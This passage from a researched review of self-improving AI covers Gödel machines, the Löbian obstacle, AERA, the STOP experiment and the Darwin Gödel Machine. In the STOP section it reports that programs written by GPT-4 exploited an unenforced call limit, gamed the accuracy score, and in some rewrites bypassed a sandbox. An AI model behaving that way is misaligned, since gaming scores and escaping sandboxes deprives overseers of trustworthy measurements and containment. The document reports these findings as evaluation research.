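The simplest way to find a proof is to generate every possible proof in order of length. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If finding a proof of *L* bits takes about 2<sup>*L*</sup> steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs the following times.

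| Length of proof | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 bits | about 10<sup>12</sup> | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | about 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 years |
| 80 bits | about 10<sup>24</sup> | 38 million years |

Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text, and a computer a thousand times faster could reach a length only ten bits greater in the same time.

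Schmidhuber's machine avoids the worst of this by searching for proof techniques instead of proofs, since a short program can write a long proof. With *K* possible instructions, a technique of *n* instructions gets about 1/*K*<sup>*n*</sup> of the running time. If the technique needs *m* steps to produce its proof, the search takes roughly *m* × *K*<sup>*n*</sup> steps. For a technique of ten instructions, chosen from 64, the search is therefore about 10<sup>18</sup> times slower than running that technique alone.

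Schmidhuber called this search optimal in order of complexity, because the factor does not grow as problems become harder. He also criticised earlier methods for ignoring constant factors that typically far exceed 10<sup>1000</sup>. He argued that the Gödel machine improves on them because it can reduce such factors by rewriting its own searcher. But the original searcher must find the proof that justifies the first such rewrite at its original speed. If it succeeds, the machine can save successful proof techniques and spend half of its later search time building on them, so its gains could compound. Yudkowsky's chicken-and-egg limit thus applies even to a machine with a perfect evaluator.

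Designers can make the first proof feasible to find by adding axioms. An axiom that makes the required technique 20 bits shorter makes the search about a million times faster. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which generally useful theorems designers should supply so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. Lenat and Feigenbaum asked much the same about everyday knowledge when they planned Cyc.

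A more capable proposer of proofs would also help. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, argue that earlier self-improving systems had to search vast spaces of low-level code, and that language models narrow the search by working in natural language. A language model could safely suggest proofs to a Gödel machine, because the machine would reject any invalid ones. This might make the design far more practical, but the language model would then supply the intelligence that the machine was supposed to do without.

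### Easy proofs and hard ones

Some improvements have simple proofs. Suppose that the problem solver often adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* with a loop, which takes a million additions when *n* is a million. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations. It is correct for *n* = 1, and if it is correct for some *n*, adding the next number gives

*n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2,

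which is the formula for *n* + 1. The formula is therefore correct for every whole number from 1 upwards. The machine also has to prove that *n*(*n* + 1) will fit in its memory, and that it will use the formula often enough to repay the time spent on the change. The hardware axioms can settle the first point, and a simple lower bound on future use may settle the second.

Schmidhuber gave a similar example, in which the machine doubles the speed of part of its proof searcher. It only needs to show that the gain over a long life outweighs the short time spent making the change, without calculating the change's exact utility. He also thought that small changes would often be easier to justify than complete rewrites. In another of his examples, a robot has no food at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should set out now and decide on the details of the route later.

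Proving that a new learning method will do better in an uncertain world is much harder. Suppose that the machine has tried a new method and the old one on 1,000 tasks, and the new one did better on 600. It can record that result as a line in a proof, but its utility function concerns future tasks. If the axioms guarantee that every task is an independent draw from the same distribution, the result is very strong evidence for the new method, because two equally good methods would produce such a lopsided score less than once in a billion such comparisons. Without an axiom that connects the past with the future, no number of tests would be enough.

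Schmidhuber answered this kind of doubt by arguing that designers can add the standard axioms of probability, and that researchers already publish many proofs about learning methods. But each of these proofs depends on assumptions about the data, and somebody has to judge whether those assumptions fit the world. In one of Schmidhuber's easy cases, the machine starts with a general learning program that needs an enormous amount of time to set itself up. The machine soon proves that it should stop the set-up and press a lever that gives a reward. The proof is short because the designers wrote axioms that already describe an environment where pressing the lever brings a reward. A learning program would normally have to discover this for itself.

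### The Löbian obstacle

An AI system that relies on formal proof can fail to approve even a close copy of itself, and more intelligence may not remove this difficulty. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied systems that approve the construction of very similar systems with similar goals, which then approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

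*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed how the obstacle affects a design close to the Gödel machine. In this design, the system has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A component that the system does not fully trust may suggest a different action, along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The system checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Anybody who trusts the proof system can see that this design does at least as well as the default.

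Now suppose that the suggested action is to install a new version with the same design and the same proof system, *T*. The current version must prove in *T* that the new one will do at least as well as its default. Since the new version will act on whatever it proves in *T*, the current version needs to rely on the following principle for every statement *φ* about its choices:

if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true.

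*T* cannot prove this principle in general. If *φ* is the false statement "0 = 1", the principle amounts to the claim that *T* never proves a contradiction, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this result to every statement *φ*: if *T* proves the principle for *φ*, it also proves *φ* itself. If *T* proved the principle for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including that every possible action is at least as good as the default.

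With ordinary axioms, then, the current version cannot justify the new one by the argument that persuades its designers. A cleverer searcher would not help, because this proof does not exist in *T*. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is still true, since it concerns only rewrites the machine has proved worthwhile, but the machine may find very few of them. He had presented it as an advantage that one proof covers all later rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this makes the proof very difficult to find, because the machine must reason about what its successors will prove.

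Simply adding the missing trust creates another problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe a system whose goal is for somebody to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Because it trusts that proof, it concludes that waiting is safe. It reasons the same way every time, so it never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. A system with only the ordinary axioms can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button.

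Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle. One is to give each version a weaker proof system than the version before. System 7 can prove that the theorems of system 6 are true, system 6 can do the same for system 5, and so on. But a machine that starts with system 7 can justify only seven rewrites this way. A more promising method uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which can prove that the next one's theorems are true for a limited class of statements. This class includes claims that something will hold at every future time *t*, provided a computer can check the claim for each *t*, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". This lets a machine in a computable environment justify rewrites indefinitely.

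It is unclear how much the obstacle matters outside proof-based systems. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect similar problems in other systems. They point out that one proposal based on probabilities runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. However, a system that judges its successors by testing them does not have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, and instead accepts some risk of error, as people do.

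### Attempts to build one

Nobody appears to have built a complete Gödel machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber began publishing on how to build one in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), followed by *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012). Ren and colleagues' 2026 survey still classes the 2012 work as an early attempt. Later systems use the name for more practical designs. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing, and *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, presents a coding system as an approximation of the optimal machine.

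Bas Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, described the work's progress in a MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had written a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and variables. Sleight divides the program's work into very small blocks and can interrupt it between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave the program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. A program could easily cripple itself but could not crash the underlying system, which stayed fixed.

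Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working out how to describe the rules by which Sleight runs programs, in a form that a program inside Sleight could reason about. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would cope. They normally reason about something that does not change, but this prover would be part of the running program it was reasoning about, and would have limited time and memory. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. Sleight therefore provided the means of self-modification before anyone had a searcher that could use it well.

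Steunebrink doubted that researchers could start a Gödel machine and just wait for it to become superintelligent. He thought they might have to raise an AI as parents raise a child, by spending time with it, testing it and correcting its mistakes. He was also helping to build AERA, a system meant to grow in this way from a small designed core.

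## AERA: a small designed system meant to grow

AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) is probably the closest anyone has come to building the small but complete starting system that Yudkowsky recommended. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, described it in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a technical report from Reykjavik University. "Autocatalytic" means that the system's parts produce and replace one another as it runs. "Endogenous" means that its behaviour comes from its own goals and operation, without direct outside control, and "reflective" means that it can observe its own operation and learn from it. The team wanted to control machines such as robots and power grids, not to copy the human mind.

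### What the designers supplied

No system can build itself from nothing, so the team gave AERA a "seed". They tested a prototype that learned to take part in interviews. Its seed contained four commands (move a hand, grab, release and point) and categories for what the prototype would observe, such as an object's colour or a speaker's role. The seed also contained a few simple models of what the commands do, for instance that grabbing attaches an object to the hand.

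The seed's top-level goals included pleasing the interviewer. No sensor can detect pleasure, so the designers wrote a model that connects this goal with the interviewer saying "thank you" or asking a new question, which can be observed.

AERA stores facts, goals, predictions and models in a single format. Whenever a model makes a prediction, the system records the model, what triggered it and the prediction, and treats this record as another observation. It can therefore learn models about its own models, such as one that describes when another usually fails.

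The seed could be small partly because it relied heavily on other software. A commercial speech recogniser turned sound into words, a second program analysed pitch and silences, and motion trackers reported the positions of labelled body parts. A fixed program called the executive ran the models and decided which to run first.

AERA can learn, plan and direct its attention from the start. It does all three by running many very small models, whereas the mind Yudkowsky described has separate parts for them. The team kept the models small so that replacing one would disturb little else. Lenat had made a similar change to EURISKO's rules.

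### How it grows

Each model connects two patterns, such as "the hand holding the cube moves left" and "the cube moves left". When AERA observes the first pattern, it predicts the second. When the second is a goal, AERA makes the first a sub-goal. Models can form chains in both directions, so a goal leads back through a series of sub-goals to a command the system can carry out.

AERA rates each model by its record. If a model has made *e* predictions and *e*⁺ of them were correct, its reliability is

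*e*⁺/(*e* + 1).

A model whose only prediction was correct therefore has a reliability of just 0.5, while one that has been right 90 times out of 100 has a reliability of 0.89. Reliable models run more often, and the system eventually deletes those with poor records.

AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or a goal is achieved unexpectedly. It reviews the events it has recently observed, sets aside those that existing models have already used, and builds a new model from each event that remains, assuming that what came first caused what followed. Nivel and colleagues admitted that this is closer to guessing than to proving.

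In one example, a system has to learn which buses go to Reykjavik University. It sees two yellow number 19 buses go there that differ only in their licence plates, so it forms a model that covers any yellow number 19. It then sees a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 go elsewhere, so it forms another model in which yellow buses generally don't go to the university, with the 19 as an exception. The system can end up with a single model that uses colour and number but ignores the plate. It has no reason to ignore colour, because every bus it saw was yellow.

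### The interview experiment

Two of the developers talked to each other through animated figures on a screen, with objects on a virtual desk between them. The prototype observed them until it could predict all the main types of event accurately. It then took the place of one of them, as either interviewer or interviewee.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Asking for blocks to be moved, and moving them | An interview about recycling |
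| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time spent observing | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the prototype learned that it could get a block moved by asking the other person to do it. It also learned to grab a block before moving it, and to use the word "it" to refer to the object involved in its most important current goal. In the second experiment, it learned to put words in the right order, take turns, point at the object under discussion, and ask a series of questions.

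The developers had also shown the prototype an interviewer cutting in as a time limit approached. Later, a person deliberately answered the prototype's first questions slowly, which it had never seen anyone do. It predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted. This is the best evidence that it had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions.

Nivel and colleagues judged the results by checking videos for errors and by using a statistical method to find sequences of events that recurred with similar timing. Simple sequences, such as a question followed by an answer, had similar timings whether or not the prototype took part. Conversations between the two people contained somewhat more complex patterns.

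The evidence has several weaknesses. The developers assessed their own system, and in the second experiment it talked to one of the people it had learned from. They expected its skills to work with other people but reported no test of this, and they did not compare the prototype with any other learning program. Each recording lasted only tens of minutes. At the pace of the conversations it had observed, the prototype would take about 100 of the roughly 200 turns in half an hour. A system that makes no mistakes in 100 turns could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%.

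The prototype gave appropriate answers to questions about pollution and energy, but its only information about either was the words it had heard people use. It had learned how to conduct this interview without learning about recycling.

### Whether the learner improved

Nivel and colleagues called the result recursive self-improvement, but the interview experiments measured only how well the prototype performed, not whether it had become better at improving itself.

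The prototype modified itself, because the models it learned were code that it ran. But it could not change the executive or its top-level goals. The team fixed the goals deliberately, since a system that could rewrite them might escape its designers' constraints. The procedure for building models from surprises also stayed the same, and it could fit only linear equations. The prototype's self-modification was therefore mostly weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

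The way AERA chooses its next step could make gains compound. It never has time to run every model on every observation, so it ranks possible steps by urgency, chance of success and usefulness to its current goals. Better models improve this ranking, which directs the system to more relevant events, and these give it better material for its next models. In the model of proposer and evaluator, this would raise *p*.

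The team did not report whether this happened. They gave the total observation time for each experiment, which does not show whether the prototype needed less experience to learn a model in the twentieth hour than in the first. The second experiment took about 480 times as long as the first, which they attributed to its more complex sentences.

AERA can also adjust how it learns by changing some of the executive's settings, such as how reliable a model must be before it may run. It can learn when to change them from records of its own workload. The team had built this function and said it worked, but the interview prototype did not use it. They also planned to let the system turn frequently used chains of models into faster machine code.

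### Testing changes by experience

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed a wider class of systems like AERA, called "experience-based AI". They thought earlier research had concentrated on whether a system could prove that a change was beneficial, and had neglected where the change would come from. AERA uses surprises to find where a change is needed, and draws candidate changes from recent events.

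The system tries these changes without proving anything first. A new model starts with low reliability, so it has little effect on the system's behaviour until it builds up a good record. Nivel and colleagues argued that AERA therefore needs no protection against destructive rewrites, unlike a Gödel machine, which may replace all its software at once.

Limiting the harm from each bad change greatly reduces the accuracy that the evaluator needs. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 helps. If a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, the evaluator can let through only about 0.1% of the bad changes before the system gets worse. If a bad change does only a hundredth as much harm, the limit rises to about 10%. A weak proposer and an imperfect evaluator can then be enough for progress, so AERA's method is a practical answer to Yudkowsky's chicken-and-egg problem, at least for small changes.

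It is less clear whether the method could improve the learning procedure itself. The system can test a model of which buses go to the university by checking its predictions about where buses go. A new way of building models makes no such predictions, so the system would have to use it for a while and compare the resulting models with those built the old way. That test takes much longer, and the system may learn badly in the meantime. Experience can also mislead, and Nivel and colleagues conceded that AERA's changes would be useless in an environment that was too deceptive.

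Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber also objected to relying on proof because a machine might perfectly optimise itself for a flawed utility function written by its designers. They wanted people to teach and test a system as it grew. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the research, that this would take extensive in-person work with the machine. Its teachers would then largely judge whether it was growing well.

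### Why the results have stayed small

The team published a shorter account of the design, *Bounded Seed-AGI* (Nivel et al., 2014), at a conference. The project's website, OpenAERA, presents the interviews and SAGE, a later test environment for comparing AI learners. Steunebrink and Nivel later proposed another design with Jerry Swan in *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022). They defined general intelligence as "work on command" and rejected the widespread belief that large language models would soon produce it.

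Other researchers still discuss AERA. In an overview of general AI, Bennett (2025) compares it with AlphaGo and with OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason. The 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues lists the 2013 work as an example of self-modification within limits set by designers. But no published experiment appears to show an AERA system growing from a small seed to a much wider range of skills than the interviews required.

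In 2013 the team said it was too early to claim that AERA would scale up, and they listed several limitations. It learned only from unexpected observations, so it had difficulty with hidden causes. It also had no curiosity, meaning that it could not form a hypothesis and run an experiment to test it. The developers had tried starting its learning with exploratory movements, but they had to insert the goals for these by hand, so they left the technique out of the interview prototype. Thórisson considers the ability to experiment essential. In *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?*, an article from the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, he says, "True understanding comes from interaction and experimentation."

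A sceptic can find deeper problems in the design. AERA estimates how likely a plan is to succeed by multiplying the reliabilities of the models in its chain. A plan that uses 20 models, each with a reliability of 0.95, gets an estimate of 0.36, and one that uses 50 gets 0.08. AERA gives unlikely plans a low priority, so it may rarely pursue long ones unless it can find shorter routes or make its models almost perfect. The argument about bias that Hall reported also applies, because simple equations and the assumption that earlier events cause later ones help the prototype learn quickly but narrow what it can learn.

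Bennett's overview starts from a broader objection, the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform systems built around researchers' ideas of how thinking works. Language models, which need no hand-written seed, are strong evidence for this. They need vastly more data than AERA's 20 hours of conversation, but nobody has shown that AERA would still need so little data to learn a vocabulary much larger than 100 words.

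The interviews support the mildest version of the claim about intelligence and self-modification. AERA started with a general learning method, a few goals and very little knowledge, and it gained useful skills by adding to its own code. The method was designed to be general, but the team demonstrated it on only one kind of task. The results do not show whether such gains compound, and they had few ways to compound because the learning procedure was fixed.

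A fairly simple experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could train one copy of AERA on several unrelated tasks, then give the same new task to that copy and to a fresh one that has only the seed. If the trained copy needed much less observation to learn the new task, and its advantage grew with each earlier task it had learned, its gains would be compounding. Repeating the test with the self-adjustment function switched off would show how much of the advantage came from changes to the way it learned.

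## The Self-Taught Optimizer: one program, three language models

The AERA team tested a single starting system, so its results can't show how much a system's initial ability matters. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). They had three language models each rewrite the same short program over several rounds, with the same task and scoring, so only the base model differed.

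The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Zelikman and colleagues compared only the two OpenAI models at first and added Mixtral in a later version of the paper. All three are now far behind the best models, so the results provide little evidence about what current systems can do. But the experiment is an unusually direct test of Yudkowsky's claim.

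### A program that rewrites itself

The researchers used "improver" to mean code that takes a program, a way of scoring it and a language model, and returns a new version of the program. They wrote the first one, the seed improver, by hand in about twenty lines. The seed improver shows the model the program and the scoring code, and tells it to propose an idea and then implement it. It requests several answers, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring version.

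An improver is itself a program, so it can work on its own code. If *L* is the language model and *I*<sub>0</sub> is the seed improver, the improver after *t* rounds is

*I*<sub>*t*</sub> = *I*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*û*, *I*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *L*).

The previous improver appears twice on the right because it does the rewriting and also supplies the code to rewrite. The remaining term, *û*, is the score for improvers, which the researchers called the meta-utility. It sets an improver to work on a collection of ordinary tasks and averages the results:

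*û*(*I*) = (1/*n*) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)).

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and each task has its own starting program *s* and its own score *u*.

The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves ordinary programs, not how well it improves improvers. The researchers assumed that a program good at the first task would probably be good at improving itself too. While the model rewrote the improver, the prompt revealed only that the score was an average over some tasks, so the model could not write a trick for one of them into the improver.

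Scoring this way takes many model calls, because the only way to judge an improver is to run it. In one version of the code, a round could test 25 candidate improvers five times each, with up to 25 model answers per test, or 3,125 answers in all. The researchers reported about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round in each run.

The seed improver returns the best of the new versions even if all of them are worse than the old one. If most of the language model's proposals are bad, the program can get worse, and the worse version then does the rewriting in the next round. In the proposer-evaluator model, a low *p* (the chance that a proposal helps) leads to a high *f* (the share of bad changes that pass), because the evaluator has nothing better to choose.

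### The parity task

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten binary digits with a label. The label is 1 if a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, for instance, a string with ones at positions 2 and 9 and a zero at position 5 has the label 0. A few labels are deliberately wrong. The program sees 100 labelled strings and must predict the labels of 20 new ones within two seconds. Random guessing is right half the time.

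The researchers wanted a puzzle that was difficult and quick to score, but not so well known that a model could have memorised the answer. Computer scientists suspect that no practical method exists for solving it with very long strings. But with ten digits, a program can try all 1,024 possible sets of positions and keep the one that fits the labels best. A competent programmer who noticed this could get almost every label right, so the models had plenty of room to improve.

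### Results with the three models

With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and with Mixtral it fell more gradually. The GPT-4 average comes from five runs. GPT-3.5 had 25 runs, and only three of them (12%) gained 3% or more.

They measured these scores on 50 new puzzles that had played no part in choosing the improvers. This matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a study of how researchers evaluate self-improving systems, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate that a system that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far will accept about four of them on average. Its measured score rises although nothing has improved.

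Before self-improvement, the seed improver scored 65% on the parity task with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues thought GPT-4 scored lower mainly because it wrote more complicated solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network for a thousand passes through the data. Anyone choosing a model for self-improvement by this score would have picked GPT-3.5, which then made the improver worse.

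Scoring well on parity and improving the improver require different skills. For parity, a model has to write a short program that works within the time limit, whereas an improver has to manage many requests to a language model, decide which answers to develop further, and work on code the model has not seen. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the second skill, which a system's score on its ordinary task may not predict well.

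### How the weaker models failed

GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable and often resembled GPT-4's. For example, it proposed genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate good solutions, and local search, which tries small changes to the best solution so far. But its code for these ideas was too simple or wrong. This differs from the lack of insight that Yudkowsky saw in EURISKO, since GPT-3.5 often proposed changes worth trying but could not implement them.

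Some of its changes did little harm to the parity programs but damaged the improver. One strategy was to replace text at random, with a small probability for each line. If that probability is 1%, a ten-line program stays unchanged 90% of the time, but a 60-line program only 55% of the time. The parity programs were shorter than the improver, so a strategy could score tolerably on parity and then damage the improver in the next round. The meta-utility did not measure this damage, because it tested improvers only on the task.

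In other GPT-3.5 runs, most of the proposed improvers did so much harm that the winner was one that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Such an improver cannot produce a better one, so progress stopped. Mixtral was poor at improving the parity programs, but it declined more slowly, partly because many of its changes to the improver were small and mostly harmless, such as a reworded prompt or better comments.

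These failures suggest that how much ability a model needs depends partly on the evaluator. If the seed improver had kept the old version whenever no new one beat it, GPT-3.5 might have stayed at the same level instead of getting worse. Repeated runs could also help. If each run has a 12% chance of a real gain, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 19 runs will succeed, and a reliable test could identify it. Zelikman and colleagues thought a better scaffold and a larger budget might make up for some of a weaker model's limitations.

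### What GPT-4 changed

GPT-4's most common strategy was beam search, which keeps several of the best versions and develops each further. It also tried to improve programs one function at a time, and it adapted simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to escape a dead end. Some of its proposals resembled scaffolds that researchers published after September 2021, when the model's training data ended. The underlying methods were old, but GPT-4 had to work out how to apply them to a program that calls a language model.

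Many of the genetic algorithms GPT-4 wrote were badly designed. They mutated programs by changing random characters, which almost always breaks them. Only a few had the language model write the mutations, which made the changes informed rather than random. Testing each candidate mattered a great deal because GPT-4 produced many bad proposals along with the good ones.

The changes also tended to become smaller and less inventive in later rounds, although there were exceptions. In one ten-round run, GPT-4 first made the improver vary how adventurous its requests were, then made it stop early when progress stalled. It didn't add a rule for alternating between new ideas and refinements of old ones until the seventh round. But most late changes were refinements, such as storing earlier results. This pattern is more like an optimiser using up its easy gains than an intelligence explosion.

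GPT-4 also found ways around its limits. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limit on model calls, programs that ignored it scored better, so the improver selected them. Another program returned its parity predictions in an unexpected format and got an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. In a separate test, the researchers generated 10,000 rewrites with each OpenAI model and looked for code that bypassed a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted programs. They found it in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's, and a warning in the code did not reduce either rate. Evaluation may therefore need to be stricter when the model proposing changes is more capable.

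### Results on other tasks

The researchers then tested one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced on parity, without further changes, on five new tasks. In 3SAT, a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. In maxcut, it must divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
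|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improved version did better on every task, by between 1.5 and 53.9 percentage points. Its gains in improving programs were therefore not specific to noisy parity.

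The published code suggests that at least part of the gain comes from having more answers to choose from. The seed improver requests one batch of answers, while the improved version requests three, at different temperatures. Temperature controls how varied a model's answers are. The improved version also contains a step meant to adjust the temperatures according to the scores, but it has no effect because the loop has already fixed which temperatures it will use.

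A fairer comparison would also give the seed improver three batches, since a benefit from self-modification means doing better with the same resources. On noisy parity, the researchers tested a simple hand-written loop that made every call it was allowed and kept building on its best version. It scored 64.2%, about three points more than the seed improver. Using the whole budget can therefore bring some improvement without self-modification, but this result doesn't show how much of the 54-point gain on 3SAT came from extra candidates.

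### What the comparison supports

STOP is good evidence for the mildest version of the claim, that a system needs some ability before it can benefit from modifying itself. The same program got better with GPT-4 and worse with the two other models. In Yudkowsky's terms, GPT-4 had enough available intelligence and the others mostly did not, at least on this task and with this evaluator.

The experiment cannot show whether compounding gains require general intelligence. All three models could write prose, answer questions and program, so they differed in skill much more than in generality. A fair test would need a model that was excellent at programming but could do little else.

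The results also count somewhat against the version that says a system must match its builders. GPT-4 improved a program that skilled researchers had written. But the researchers had deliberately kept that program simple, and they did not believe STOP's scaffolds were better than the ones experts had engineered by hand.

It is less clear whether the gains compounded. Each round used the improver from the round before, so the rising average with GPT-4 is consistent with compounding. But the average might have risen just as fast if the seed improver had done all the rewriting, and the researchers did not report that comparison. They acknowledged that an improver can get better at the task without getting better at improving itself.

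The language model supplied nearly all the ideas, but it never changed, which the researchers called a fundamental limitation. A better scaffold could make fuller use of GPT-4's ability but could not teach it anything that would last beyond a prompt.

Three models are also too few to locate a threshold. They differed in size, training data and training method, and any of these could explain the results. The 12% figure is imprecise, because three successes in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 30%. The researchers thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model of the time, though later agents that rewrite their own scaffolds run on open models.

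Research on a different form of self-improvement suggests a similar threshold, but findings differ on where it lies. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with one billion parameters failed to improve by revising its own answers, and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. But it cites other work in which models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters did improve.

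### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of STOP with later models. Some recent studies have repeated part of its design by giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting program and comparing the results. Without this control, a later improver may look better only because its starting program is easier to improve. Chen and colleagues examined eight well-known works that claim to have produced a better improver and found that only STOP had made this comparison. They classed its result as mixed because the improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with the other two models.

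Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. They improved one copy of a system with their original improver and another copy with an updated improver. With equal budgets, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared an agent their system had discovered with one that people had developed over two years. They used each agent as the improver in three runs from the same starting point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the comparison inconclusive.

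Neither comparison varied the base model as STOP did, but *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) compared different models that rewrite their own prompts and decide which drafts to keep. Anthropic's Claude Opus rejected 71.6% of its drafts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected only 3.6%. Claude also tested its drafts in 14 to 18 conversations at each stage, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o. STOP used a fixed score to choose between candidates, so the base model mainly affected the quality of the proposals. When a model also evaluates the candidates, its ability affects *f* as well as *p*. But the study measured whether the models stopped making changes, not whether the changes improved them, so it doesn't show that Claude's stricter testing led to larger gains.

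## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

The STOP paper reports no run in which the original improver did all the rewriting. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) includes this comparison for a larger system. Unlike Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, this system relies on tests instead of proofs.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system improves coding agents, which are language models with a scaffold that lets them read files, edit them and run programs until they finish a task. The starting agent was deliberately basic. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing, which could only display or replace whole files. Its base model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. The model's parameters never changed, so any improvement had to come from changes to the scaffold.

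The system makes one new agent in each of 80 rounds. It first chooses a parent from its archive, which at first holds only the starting agent. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. o1 picks one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is the new agent.

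The new agent first attempts ten coding tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it, since it could neither solve tasks nor modify itself. Otherwise it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, and attempts more tasks, which give a better estimate of its ability.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score *α*, between 0 and 1, and on the number *n* of working agents it has already produced. The chance is proportional to

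1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves 20% and has no offspring gets about 0.05. The formula favours strong agents with few offspring, but a weak agent always has some chance of being selected.

The agents could not change this formula, the archive, the tests or the step in which o1 decides what to improve.

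### What the agents gained

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of coding tasks. SWE-bench contains real problems that people reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the base model during testing, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

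On the full Polyglot set, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The 50-task sample was no easier for the starting agent, so the best agent's 38.0% on it probably included some luck. The system had picked that agent from dozens of candidates by their scores on the same tasks.

The most useful changes let the agents view part of a file, replace a particular piece of text, and use a model to choose the best of several attempts at a task. Making several attempts takes more computation than making one, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation and not from self-modification.

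When o1 diagnosed a failure on SWE-bench, it had access to that task's hidden tests and might have passed on the answers. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development, so most of its gains were not specific to one set of tasks.

These results are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a system must match its builders before it can improve on their work. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models did not yet reason as well as expert programmers. But the best SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. The best Polyglot agent easily beat Aider, a program that human developers had tested against that benchmark for over a year. Some commercial agents were ahead,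 and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

### Whether the gains led to further gains

To find out what each part of the system contributed, the researchers ran versions with one part changed.

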